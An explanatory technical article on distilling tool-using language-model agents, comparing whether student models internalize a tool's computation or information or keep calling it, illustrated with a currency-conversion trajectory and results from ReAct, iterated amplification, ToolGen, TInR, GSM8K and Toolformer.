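# Distilling tool-using AI agents: internalizing tools or continuing to call them

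## Tool-using agents, distillation and the choice between internalizing and retaining

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It draws on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also draws on its context, the text it has received and written so far in the current task. Developers extend such a model by connecting it to tools, which are outside programs such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine. An agent is a model that works on a task over several steps and uses tools to do so. It usually performs better than the same model on its own.

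An agent's work also leaves a written record, and developers can train another model on it, which is called distillation. The new model may learn to do the tool's job itself, or it may learn to use the same tool competently. Distilling a tool-using agent therefore involves choosing between these outcomes, whether or not the developer does so deliberately.

### How a model calls a tool

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs and outputs look like. The model then writes a structured text request, called a *tool call*. A program outside the model, such as a calculator, runs the operation, and the result, called an *observation*, goes back into the conversation.

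OpenAI's guide to *function calling* illustrates the same exchange with a question about the weather in Paris. The application fetches a data record (temperature 25, unit C) and sends it to the model along with the tool's definition, the original prompt and the model's own call. The model then writes that it is 25 degrees in Paris. To the model, all of this is text, some of which it wrote and some of which came from elsewhere.

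Now take the question "What do 19 units at 384 euros cost in dollars at today's rate?" and an agent with a calculator and a search engine. Assume that a euro buys 1.10 dollars today. The full record could look like this:

| Step | Kind of text | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning | First the total in euros, then the conversion. | Model |
| 2 | Tool call | calculator: 384 × 19 | Model |
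| 3 | Observation | 7,296 | Calculator |
| 4 | Reasoning | The total is 7,296 euros. The current exchange rate is missing. | Model |
| 5 | Tool call | search: euro to dollar rate today | Model |
| 6 | Observation | 1 euro = 1.10 dollars | Search engine |
| 7 | Reasoning | 7,296 × 1.10 = 8,025.60 | Model |
| 8 | Final answer | 8,025.60 dollars | Model |

Such a record, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer, is a *trajectory*. One of its two observations, 7,296, can be worked out by hand from figures in the question, but the other, 1.10, can't be obtained by arithmetic. In step 7, the model multiplies on its own, though it could have called the calculator a second time. Even within one trajectory, the division of work between the model and the tool is somewhat arbitrary.

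In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced a format that researchers still use. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few hand-written examples in which thoughts alternate with actions on Wikipedia. They defined a thought as an action in the space of language. It changes only the context, so no observation follows it. They deliberately kept the tools primitive. The search action returned the first five sentences of an article, and the lookup action returned the next sentence containing a given string.

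Even these tools changed how the model failed. On FEVER, a test of fact-checking, the tool-using version scored 60.9 percent against 56.3 for the same model reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, it scored slightly lower, 27.4 against 29.4. Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories and sorted the failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. But 47 percent of the tool user's failures were reasoning errors (16 percent without tools), often loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action, and another 23 percent followed from searches that returned nothing useful. PaLM is weak by present standards, so its scores matter little now. The change in the type of failure is more interesting, because the tool removed one weakness and introduced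 others.

### Teacher and student

In distillation, a *student* model learns to reproduce the behavior of a stronger or slower system, the *teacher*. In the simplest version, the student receives a question, and training raises the probability it assigns to the teacher's answer. When the training data are trajectories, the student receives the history up to some step, and training raises the probability of what the teacher wrote next. A loss mask, which specifies which tokens count as targets, can exclude the observations. The student and teacher can be the same system, since *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also counts as distillation the case in which an agent learns from its own earlier work.

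*ReAct* includes a small early example of distilling tool use. Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, on 3,000 trajectories that had reached correct answers. Before this training, the small models did worse with the ReAct format than with any of the three simpler prompting methods in the comparison, but afterwards they did best with ReAct. The trained 8-billion-parameter model also beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the methods. So a student can learn to use a tool well from recorded trajectories. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training on teacher-written tool trajectories as a common first stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

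A student has *internalized* a tool when it supplies from its own weights what the tool used to supply. Developers *retain* the tool when they train the student to keep calling it in deployment. The literature uses "internalized" more loosely, in ways that don't settle whether the model or the tool does a task such as multiplication. For Luo and colleagues, knowledge is internalized once it is in the model's parameters, and that includes the skill of calling a search engine. *TInR* (2026) has "tool-internalized" in its title, but its model has learned only the tools' documentation and still calls the tools.

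The same starting model can learn to stop calling tools or to keep calling them, depending on its training data. *SpatialCLI* (2026) trained several variants of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, and counted tool calls on benchmarks where tools were available. Before this training, the model called a tool on 99.3 percent of the samples. The variant trained on final answers alone never called one, and the variant trained on written reasoning plus answers did so on 0.4 percent. The variant trained on recordings of tool use called a tool on 81.0 percent. These counts don't show whether the variants that stopped or nearly stopped calling tools had learned to do the tools' job themselves.

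### The loop of amplification and distillation

Developers can repeat the procedure by adding tools to the student, recording its work and training the next student on that record. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them want, Paul Christiano proposed this idea as a way to train models on tasks that no human can demonstrate or judge. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers. A person who cannot do or check the whole job may still be able to split it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and interactions between the two.

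In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested, a human expert H receives several copies of the current model X as assistants. H poses subquestions, the copies answer them, and H combines the answers. This team should do better than X alone, so X can learn from it. An *amplified agent* is, generally, a model or person with added resources of this kind, and the agent in the currency example is one too, with a calculator and a search engine as the resources. If Mₙ is the model after round n, the whole scheme fits on a line:

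Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(Mₙ))

Developers amplify Mₙ, train Mₙ₊₁ to imitate the amplified system at a lower running cost, and start again with Mₙ₊₁.

Ajeya Cotra's summary of the proposal, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a tree search uses the suggestions to look ahead and find better moves, and the network then learns to predict the search's results. The next search starts from the improved network. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) remark in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that the network of the closely related AlphaZero is impressive by human standards but doesn't reach perfect play alone, and that it is formidable in combination with the search. In this best-known example of the loop, the network internalized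 a good deal of the search, and the designers still kept the search for competitive matches.

The 2018 experiments also include both options, each in a separate model. Each transcript consists of a question, a series of subquestions with their subanswers, and a final answer. A tool trajectory has the same structure, with tool calls in place of subquestions and observations in place of subanswers. One model, H′, learned to predict what the expert writes, so it learned to keep asking subquestions. The other, X, was trained only on questions and final answers, so it learned to answer without the intermediate steps. Christiano and colleagues say that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training".

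X learned to solve five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph of 64 vertices, nearly as well as a model trained on correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed tens of thousands of decompositions from the expert, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labeled examples. These results have limited bearing on tools, partly because a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human expert. Also, every answer followed from the data that X received with the question, so X never needed outside information such as an exchange rate.

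Christiano's aim was safety, and he intends each step to preserve alignment. Cotra explains the reasoning using the example of a personal assistant. If every copy of the model acts as H would, then a team of copies directed by H should pursue what H wants. A student that learns to imitate the team should do so too, if the training methods are narrow enough to add no new behavior. (Preserving the overseer's intent is different from preserving the agent's answers and needs its own definition, and small losses may grow from round to round.) Cotra says that preserving alignment in both steps is necessary but probably not sufficient, and that both procedures rely on capabilities nobody has yet.

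In Cotra's summary, the hope concerns the learned components of an AI system, and it holds only if the non-learned components, "such as search or logic", also preserve alignment and maintain performance when the system runs. A calculator is a non-learned component, and a search engine is at least a component that the loop did not train. Cotra includes such aids in the amplified system, where H may use "other tools such as external memory" alongside the copies of the model. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, a critique of an earlier form of the scheme, treats this as a real limit. It reports that Christiano acknowledged that his method aligns systems that work through learning and does not cover forms of cognition that are hard to learn, again with search and logic as the examples.

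The proviso does not clearly favor either option. If Mₙ₊₁ keeps calling the search engine, someone has to vouch for it at deployment and in every later round. If Mₙ₊₁ internalizes the search engine's work, the deployed model no longer includes the search engine, but the training data has already been shaped by it. A manipulated search result in a trajectory can become part of what the student knows, and readers of the student's later answers won't see where it came from.

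Present-day loops also tend to run without a human directing each round. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026), the current model produces trajectories of web research, a language model condenses them into written lessons, and training distills the behavior of a model given these lessons into the next model. Then the cycle repeats. Cotra's argument depends on H directing every round, so it does not automatically apply to a loop directed by models.

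### Doing the tool's work or calling the tool

After training on trajectories like the one in the table, should Mₙ₊₁ do the tool's work itself or call the tool? Evans and colleagues use the same product, 384 × 19, to explain the first option. A model can split it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 and keep splitting until only single-digit multiplications and multiplications by ten remain. Training on the answers assembled from these parts then lets the model skip more and more of the splitting until, if all goes well, it gives 7,296 in one step.

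Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a small standard network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single pass, even when trained on correct answers. When developers distill a complicated program into a network, they expect approximation errors, usually larger on inputs unlike the training data. They suggest using a model that can detect when its quick answer is likely to be wrong and fall back on the slow procedure, which amounts to retaining the tool for hard cases.

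The calculator is therefore the better choice for accuracy, but its effect on speed and cost is less clear. Every call adds text and a wait for an outside program, but *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) points out that a tool can also shorten work that would otherwise require very long written reasoning. One calculator call costs more than having the model produce 7,296 directly, but probably less than having it write out the long multiplication.

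Retaining a tool also means depending on it. Luo and colleagues warn that changing a tool's schema, the declared format of its inputs, can break the calls a trained model has learned to write. A student that no longer needs its teacher can still depend on tools. *AgentTune* (2026) distills a 9-billion-parameter agent for legal texts into students of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger student can run on an organization's own machines without calling any outside model. But it has learned to work by retrieving evidence, so it still needs a source to retrieve it from.

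Tool calls help anyone who has to check the agent's work. In the currency trajectory, the 1.10 appears on its own line as a search result, so a reader who doubts the final figure can look up the rate. Yao and colleagues made the same point about their Wikipedia agent, whose readers could separate what the model already knew from what it had fetched. Luo and colleagues add that an exact instruction is harder to inspect or update once it is in the weights. They would put frequent behavior, where delay matters, into the weights and keep exact or changing knowledge in resources outside the model. They offer this as a judgment in a survey and did not test it experimentally. Under this division, the exchange rate should clearly come from the search engine. The multiplication is harder to place, because an agent that prices orders all day needs it constantly and also needs it to be exact.

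## What a student can take over from a tool, and how the training target decides it

A calculator and a search engine contribute different things, so whether a student should learn to multiply is a separate question from whether it should learn an exchange rate. Using either tool also requires some abilities of the agent itself. In the currency example, the agent had to recognize that a search engine was available, write a call to it, and detect at step 4 that a figure was missing. A student can learn any one of these things without the others. Which ones it learns depends mainly on the training target, the text that the developer trains it to predict.

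### Interface, judgment, computation and information

| What the student learns | In the currency example | What changes at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The interface: names, arguments, documentation | There is a calculator and a search engine, and each takes a call in a certain form | The student needs no manual but still calls the tool |
| The judgment of when to call | The exchange rate is missing, so search for it | The student calls at suitable moments but still calls the tool |
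| The computation | 384 × 19 is 7,296 | The student can do without the calculator |
| The information | A euro buys 1.10 dollars today | The student can do without the search engine until the rate changes |

Strictly, only taking over the computation or the information counts as internalizing a tool, because the tool itself used to supply only those two. Researchers use the word for all four. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, use it for the interface. Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, use it for the computation. They train an image-reading model to do work such as recognizing text or locating objects, which it would otherwise request from outside programs. Luo and colleagues use the word broadly enough to include the skill of calling a tool, and their usage would also cover a fact that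 a search once returned.

When a developer reports that a model has internalized its tools, this can mean that the model no longer needs the tools or only that it no longer needs their documentation, and someone deciding whether to keep paying for a search engine has to know which is meant.

### Training the interface into the weights

A developer normally lists the available tools in the prompt. With thousands of tools, the list no longer fits, so a separate retrieval program has to pick a few candidates for each request. *ToolGen* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) stores the list in the model's weights instead. It gives each of 46,985 real programming interfaces its own new token in the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model selects a tool by writing its token.

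Their training had three stages. In the first, the model read a tool's documentation and learned to produce the tool's token, which amounts to minimizing this sum over all tools d:

−Σ log p(token of d | documentation of d)

In the second stage, the input was a user's request instead of the documentation, so the model learned which tools a request needs. In the last stage, it learned from whole trajectories, in which it wrote a thought, a tool token and the arguments, then read the tool's result.

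The trained model found tools more accurately than a purpose-built retrieval model. Both received a ranking score out of 100 for the first tool they proposed from the whole collection. On requests that need a single tool, the trained model scored 87.67 and the retrieval model 72.31. The gap was wider on the hardest group of requests, which combine several tools, where they scored 79.00 and 52.00.

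This advantage nearly vanished when the task was to complete the request. ToolGen solved 53.28 percent of the solvable requests. A rival that Wang and colleagues trained from the same Llama model, and that relied on the retrieval program, solved 51.55 percent. When they handed the rival the right tools directly, it still solved only 52.78 percent. Finding the tool was evidently not the main difficulty, so a better memory for the catalog couldn't help much. (The "right" tools were those that ChatGPT had picked, and GPT-4 simulated the outputs of tools that failed, so these percentages are somewhat soft.)

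ToolGen also still uses documentation. The model chooses a tool from what its weights store and writes that tool's token. The program around it then fetches the tool's documentation and puts it in the context, and the model takes much of the detail from there when it writes the arguments.

*TInR* uses the same two steps, although its definition of the task rules out external documentation. It also trains the model in reverse, to write out a tool's documentation from its token, and finishes with reinforcement learning that rewards correct tools and arguments. On requests from a benchmark outside its training data, 26.00 percent of its tool-calling outputs matched the reference exactly, compared with 22.01 percent for ToolGen and 17.45 percent for the best pairing of a retrieval program with a tool-using model. It handled about nine requests a minute, while a model that reads the documentation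 in its prompt handled between two and five with catalogs of 200 to 500 tools.

An ablation that removes the documentation shows how much of this performance depends on it. When the *TInR* model had to write the complete call without the documentation, its exact matches on familiar kinds of requests fell from 61.31 to 43.40 percent. It still chose the right tools nearly as often (72.94 percent, down from 77.25), but its arguments got much worse (50.72, down from 66.27), so it had learned which tool to use better than how to call it.

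The manual also helps the model when a tool changes. After GPT-5 rewrote the names and descriptions of tools and parameters, exact matches fell only to 58.25 percent. *TInR* attributes this to the model seeing the manual before it fills in the arguments. Entirely new tools require more training. A model trained on one batch of tools scored 15.53 percent on tasks from a second batch, and about 60 percent after further training on that batch.

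Shemla and colleagues removed the documentation completely, though their catalog was far smaller. Their 23 tools are for people who maintain industrial equipment. One test question asks which failure modes of a machine called Chiller 6 can be identified from its sensors. The correct plan has four calls: look up the machine's identifier, list its sensors, list its known failure modes, and match the failure modes to the sensors. A teacher model had the full catalog when constructing the training data, but the student was given only the question, instructions on the output format, and the plan it had to produce.

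They trained two small open-weight models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B, with QLoRA, which freezes the original weights in compressed form and trains a small set of additional ones. Leaving out the catalog cut the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its set of tools overlapped with the set in the reference plan. Before training, Gemma scored 0 without the catalog and 0.47 with it. After training, it scored 0.64 without the catalog in the main run and 0.65 in the best one.

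These results don't show that weights are a better place for a catalog than the prompt, because the trained model had also practiced writing plans of this kind and the untrained model had not. Shemla and colleagues didn't test a trained model with the catalog in its prompt, and they acknowledge that this comparison is still to be made. Their test set has only 30 scenarios, and a language model gave noticeably different grades to the plans from two runs with the same settings (3.60 and 3.88 out of 5).

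The training also damaged other abilities. On 100 general multiple-choice questions, Gemma's score fell from 84 to 67 percent and Qwen's from 75 to 46. This may be acceptable for a model that only plans maintenance work, but it seems a large loss for saving 2,200 tokens of prompt if the model also has to talk to people.

The three studies also tried different ways of teaching an interface and found that models learn little from documentation alone. When Wang and colleagues left out the stage that links requests to tools, ToolGen's score on single-tool requests dropped from 87.67 to 10.17. Leaving out the stage that links documentation to tools lowered it by less than four points. Shemla and colleagues found that training on facts about the tools produced poor plans (2.59 out of 5), while training on example plans alone produced the best (3.90).

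*TInR* found documentation more useful than Wang and colleagues did. Leaving out its documentation-to-token training hurt performance about as much as leaving out practice with requests. The difference may come from the amount of practice, since *TInR* had roughly one training request per tool and Wang and colleagues had about four. Either way, what a student can do after training depends heavily on what it had to predict and what it could read while predicting it, and this also holds for the rest of the trajectory.

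### Four training targets

Let q be the question and y the final answer. In round k of the trajectory, the teacher writes reasoning rₖ and a call cₖ, and the tool returns an observation oₖ. In the last round, the teacher writes reasoning and then the answer y instead of a call. Let hₖ be everything in the rounds before round k, including the observations, and let p(A | B) be the probability that the student assigns to text A after reading text B. Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss L, which makes the target text more probable.

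A developer can turn the same trajectory into four different targets:

- (a) The answer only: L = −log p(y | q)
- (b) Written reasoning and the answer: L = −log p(r′, y | q), where r′ is a rewritten version of the reasoning that presents the tools' results as if the model had found them
- (c) The trajectory with observations masked: L = −Σₖ log p(rₖ, cₖ | q, hₖ)
- (d) The whole trajectory: L = −Σₖ log p(rₖ, cₖ | q, hₖ) − Σₖ log p(oₖ | q, hₖ, rₖ, cₖ)

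The last two differ only by the second sum in (d), so a developer can switch between them with a loss mask. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens of the trajectory, both are cases of one formula:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(zₜ | q, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

The mask is the list of values mₜ. The student learns to predict the tokens with mₜ = 1, which are the targets, and reads those with mₜ = 0 only as context. Setting mₜ to 0 for every observation token gives (c), and setting it to 1 for all tokens gives (d).

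In the currency example, the rewritten reasoning for (b) could be: "I'll find the total in euros, then convert it to dollars. The total is 384 × 19 = 7,296 euros. A euro is worth 1.10 dollars today, so that is 7,296 × 1.10 = 8,025.60 dollars." The four targets treat the trajectory as follows.

| Step | Text | (a) Answer only | (b) Written reasoning | (c) Observations masked | (d) Whole trajectory |
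|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | The question | context | context | context | context |
| 1 | First the total in euros, then the conversion. | absent | target | target | target |
| 2 | calculator: 384 × 19 | absent | absent as a call | target | target |
| 3 | 7,296 | absent | target, reworded | context | target |
| 4 | The total is 7,296 euros. The current exchange rate is missing. | absent | target, first sentence only | target | target |
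| 5 | search: euro to dollar rate today | absent | absent | target | target |
| 6 | 1 euro = 1.10 dollars | absent | target, reworded | context | target |
| 7 | 7,296 × 1.10 = 8,025.60 | absent | target | target | target |
| 8 | 8,025.60 dollars | target | target | target | target |

### What the student learns without the calls

A student trained on answers alone must produce 8,025.60 directly from the question, without writing any intermediate steps. It has to multiply 384 by 19 and convert the result using a rate that the question doesn't contain. The training data doesn't show that the teacher did this in stages, or that the rate came from a search.

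*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gave an early measurement of how much accuracy a model loses on school arithmetic when it is trained on answers without the steps. The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the test problems when trained on full written solutions and 5.2 percent when trained to give the final answer directly. Models have since improved so much that the absolute numbers are obsolete. The comparison also mixes two effects, because the written solutions included calls to a calculator, and the model trained only on final answers presumably lost the calculator as well as the steps.

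Written reasoning lets the student work through intermediate steps before it answers. Target (b) has the same form as ordinary reasoning distillation, in which a teacher solves a problem step by step and the student imitates the solution. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses that method as a baseline. The teacher in that baseline wrote its reasoning without calling tools, so a model had produced every figure itself. In the rewritten currency example, by contrast, 7,296 came from a calculator and 1.10 from a search engine, but the rewritten text doesn't show this.

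This may be harmless for the multiplication. The student is trained to continue "384 × 19 =" with 7,296, and many such examples can make it better at multiplying because the answer follows from the preceding text. The developer can help by having the rewritten text split the product into easier parts.

The exchange rate is different, because a student can't derive 1.10 from the question, however skilled it is. In training, it can at best learn which rates were common when the teacher made its recordings. At deployment, it will write "A euro buys 1.08 dollars today" in the same confident form, without having searched for the rate. Target (b) therefore trains the student to make up information whenever the teacher had to look it up. Target (a) does too, but the problem is harder to notice because the student never writes out the invented rate.

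A student trained on answers or on written reasoning doesn't learn when to call a tool, because neither target contains a tool call. The SpatialCLI variants trained on these targets therefore made almost no calls.

### What the student learns from calls with masked results

When observations are masked from the loss, the student learns to write tool calls and to continue from whatever the tool returns. Kang and colleagues train their small tool-using students with this target. In their notation, as in formula (c) above, the loss covers the reasoning and the actions, and the observations are only part of the input.

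Training on tool calls also teaches the student when to call a tool. At step 4 the student learns to notice that the rate is missing, and at step 5 it learns to search for it. At step 7 it learns to compute 7,296 × 1.10 without the calculator, because this teacher did. The student thus copies the teacher's choices about what to delegate, including arbitrary ones. If the teacher tended to do such multiplications itself and sometimes got them wrong, the student would pick up the habit and some of the errors. Training on a masked trajectory can therefore still teach the student the part of the computation that the teacher didn't delegate.

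The mask removes the observation (the tool's result) from what the student is trained to predict, but leaves it in the context, so the student still conditions on it when predicting everything that comes later.

Under (b), the student first has to write 7,296 directly after "384 × 19 =". The number appears nowhere earlier, so the student can only work it out or remember it. Under (c), the student first writes it in "The total is 7,296 euros", a few tokens after the calculator's output, where copying is much easier than multiplying. The same digits, counted the same way in the loss, therefore train arithmetic under (b) and copying under (c). For a student that will have a calculator at deployment, copying is the right skill, and it transfers to products that the student has never seen.

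Training also affects how the student processes the masked text. To write 7,296 at step 4, the network uses internal representations it built while reading step 3, so training that improves the prediction at step 4 also adjusts the weights that produced those representations. The student gets better at reading calculator output and search results even though it isn't trained to predict them.

Some of the tool's information can also reach the weights through the teacher's own writing. At step 7, 1.10 appears outside any observation, so it is a target even under (c). The student can copy it from step 6, so it has little need to memorize it. But if thousands of trajectories recorded in the same week all contain the same rate, the student may well learn that rate anyway.

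The same goes for bad results. Suppose the search had returned a false rate and the teacher had used it. The false rate would be masked at step 6 and trained on at step 7, and so would the wrong total that follows from it. To keep such a result out of the student, a developer has to remove the whole trajectory, or at least everything that depends on the result. Kang and colleagues discard trajectories that end in a wrong answer. This filter is sensible, but it misses bad results that leave the answer correct, and it requires someone to know the right answer.

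### What the student learns when results are targets too

Under (d), the student also has to predict what the tool will return. For the calculator, this teaches the same arithmetic as (b), in a different format. For the search engine, it again means guessing the exchange rates of the training period. The student also learns what results look like, for example that a search answer comes as "1 euro =" followed by a number with two decimals.

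Search results cause a practical problem here because they are often long. Suppose a query of 10 tokens brings back a page of 2,000. The loss then contains 200 terms about the page for every term about the query, and most of the training effort goes into predicting text that the student will never have to write. Cui and colleagues, who do want their student to reproduce what its tools return, keep the two kinds of text apart. They compute a masked trajectory loss, add a separate loss averaged over the observation tokens, and control the second with a weight α:

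L = L(trajectory without observations) + α · L(observations)

When α is zero, this is target (c). Raising α puts more emphasis on doing the tool's work, and the balance no longer depends on the length of the observations.

The training formula printed in *TInR* does not mask the tools' outputs. It sums over every token of the trajectory, and the paper defines a trajectory to include those outputs. If the code follows the formula, the model also learns to imitate the tools, even though its developers intend it to keep calling them. This matters little as long as real tools handle the calls.

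Training on the results of calls is an old practice. The written solutions in GSM8K contain annotations for a calculator. Where a solution multiplies 4 by 2, the text includes "4*2=8" between double angle brackets and then continues with 8. Cobbe and colleagues generated these annotations with fixed rules and a trained language model, rather than having the people who wrote the solutions add them. This method rarely made a wrong annotation but often missed a line that could have had one. A model trained on these solutions therefore learns to leave out the calculator in some places only because the annotation program did.

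During training, Cobbe and colleagues treated the annotations like the rest of the solution. The model was trained to predict the expression, the equals sign and the result as ordinary tokens, so this was target (d). When they trained verifiers, which are models that judge whether a solution is correct, they excluded the question's tokens from the loss but kept the calculator's results.

The calculator was used only at test time. Whenever the model had written a well-formed expression up to the equals sign, a short Python program evaluated it, and the result replaced the token or tokens the model would have produced next. The published sample solutions show traces of this: several of the models' divisions give results such as 54.0 and 18.0 rather than 54 and 18, which is how Python returns quotients.

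If the evaluation failed or took too long, the program skipped the annotation and the model continued generating. The model had learned to put a number after the equals sign, so it wrote one itself. A reader couldn't tell from the annotation's form that the result hadn't come from a calculator. Toolformer, a later system that trains a model on text containing tool calls and their results, likewise has to interrupt the model at the right point to insert the real result.

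The general risk of target (d) is that the student writes the observation itself. In training, an observation always followed a call, so that is the most probable next text. The program that hosts the agent has to detect the end of the call, stop the student, run the tool and insert the real result before the student continues. If the program misses the end of the call, perhaps because the student formatted it slightly differently, the student keeps writing. It might write 7,286 instead of 7,296, or an exchange rate from some earlier month, such as "1 euro = 1.08 dollars". It then treats this text like any other observation and bases the rest of its answer on it.

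Masking the observations reduces this risk, since the student isn't trained to write them, but doesn't remove it. A language model will continue almost any text if nothing stops it, and it may have seen many records of program calls and their outputs before distillation. The developer should therefore include the marker that ends a call in the training targets, so that the student reliably writes it. The host program has to stop generation at that marker in any case.

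An invented observation also makes the agent's work harder to check. The student can produce a line that looks exactly like the search result at step 6, so the trajectory alone does not prove that a search took place. Checking that requires the host program to keep its own log of the calls it ran and the results it received.

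## Students that keep calling tools: Toolformer, program-aided distillation and agent distillation

A student that keeps calling tools has to learn where a call helps, how to write it and how to use the result. Developers usually teach this with recordings of tool use, so they first need recordings with useful calls. An early method created them from ordinary web text, without a stronger teacher.

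### How Toolformer finds useful calls

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model insert tool calls into web text, kept the calls that made the text easier to predict, and trained the same model on the text with those calls included. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters that is very weak by present standards. The tools were a four-function calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translation program and a question-answering system.

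The procedure has five steps:

1. **Sampling.** The model receives a few examples of calls to one tool, followed by a piece of web text. For every position in the text, Schick and colleagues compute the probability that the model would open a call there. They keep the likeliest positions and sample several calls for each.
2. **Executing.** The tools run all of these calls and return their results as text.
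3. **Filtering.** A call survives only if its result helps the model predict the words that follow.
4. **Fine-tuning.** Schick and colleagues insert the surviving calls and their results into the original text and train the model on it.
5. **Stopping for the result.** In use, the host program interrupts the model at the marker that separates a call from its result, and inserts the real result there.

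The third step needs a measure of help. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the tokens of the text, i the position of the candidate call, and z some extra text that the model reads first. The loss is

Lᵢ(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j from i to n.

The weights w are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens after the call and zero for the rest, so a call has to prove useful almost at once. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of two losses, one with no call at all and one with a call but no result. A call survives if

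L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ_f,

where τ_f is a threshold that Schick and colleagues set separately for each tool.

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "19 units at 384 euros cost 7,296 euros in total", and the candidate is a calculator call for 384 × 19 just before "7,296". The probabilities in this table are invented, but the loss is calculated from them using the formula.

| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
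|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5/15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| , | 4/15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 296 | 3/15 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.95 |
| euros | 2/15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| in | 1/15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Loss** | | 2.10 | 1.88 | 0.11 |

Here L⁻ is 1.88, because the bare call helps a little by repeating the two factors. The difference is 1.88 − 0.11 = 1.77, so the call passes a threshold of 1.0 but not one of 2.0. Because L⁻ includes the bare call, a call passes only if its result lowers the loss by at least the threshold.

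The real scores fall in a similar range. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the words "6,853 kilometers", scored 2.08. In a text about the temperature of Venus, a division of 735 by 499 scored 1.59. In a text about hospital patients that contained the phrase "85 patients (23%)", a call dividing 85 by 23 scored −0.02. The filter lets some noise through. A search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92 even though it returned an unrelated passage about a 1971 hit single. Schick and colleagues think a little noise may help, because it keeps the model from blindly following every result.

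This filter measures whether a tool's result agrees with the text, not whether it is true. If the web page had given a wrong product, the calculator's correct answer would have made the page harder to predict, and the filter would probably have removed the call. It would have kept a false search result that matched a false page.

Useful calculator calls were also rare. At a threshold of 1.0, the final data contained 994 examples with calculator calls and 60,974 with Wikipedia searches. Schick and colleagues suggest applying the method repeatedly to get more examples from the same documents, which would make it the loop of amplification and distillation.

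Even after training, the model often did not call its tools. When it always wrote the most likely next token, it made a call on 40.3 percent of the statements in one test of factual knowledge and on 8.5 percent of the questions in another. For the main results, Schick and colleagues therefore had the model start a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely tokens. This raised the call rates to 98.1 and 100 percent, and the scores from 47.8 to 53.5 on the first test and from 19.3 to 26.3 on the second.

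However, the looser rule made the model worse at selecting which statements to complete without a tool. Under ordinary decoding, it showed some ability to do this. On the first test, it scored 44.3 on the statements it completed without a call when calls were allowed, compared with 34.9 when it had to complete all of them alone. Under the looser rule, it scored only 22.5 on the few statements for which it made no call. So part of what looks like learned judgment in Toolformer's results came from a setting in the host program.

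### What Toolformer could do with its calls disabled

Schick and colleagues also tested the trained model without its tools, by setting the probability of starting a tool call to zero. They compared it with a GPT-J they had trained on web text without tool calls. The first three columns below are parts of LAMA, a benchmark in which a model completes a statement with a missing fact. The other three are sets of school math problems.

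| Model | SQuAD | Google-RE | T-REx | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, untrained | 17.8 | 4.9 | 31.9 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-J, trained on text without calls | 19.2 | 5.6 | 33.2 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 22.1 | 6.3 | 34.9 | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer, calls enabled | 33.8 | 11.5 | 53.5 | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |

Even with its tool calls disabled, Toolformer beat the comparison model in all six columns. Training meant to teach it to call tools apparently also taught it to do a little of the tools' work.

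For mathematics, the Toolformer paper suggests that training on many calls and their results improved the model's own arithmetic. This fits the training target, because the paper uses a standard language-modeling loss and describes no mask, so the model had to predict the calculator's results as well as the calls. The paper does not explain the gains on LAMA.

The choice of texts may account for some of the difference. Schick and colleagues dropped every text in which no call survived the filter, and a text with a surviving call probably contains more facts or calculations than an average web page. They describe the comparison model as trained on the wider collection. Training two more models on the filtered texts, one with the results masked and one with the calls removed, would separate the explanations, but they report no such test.

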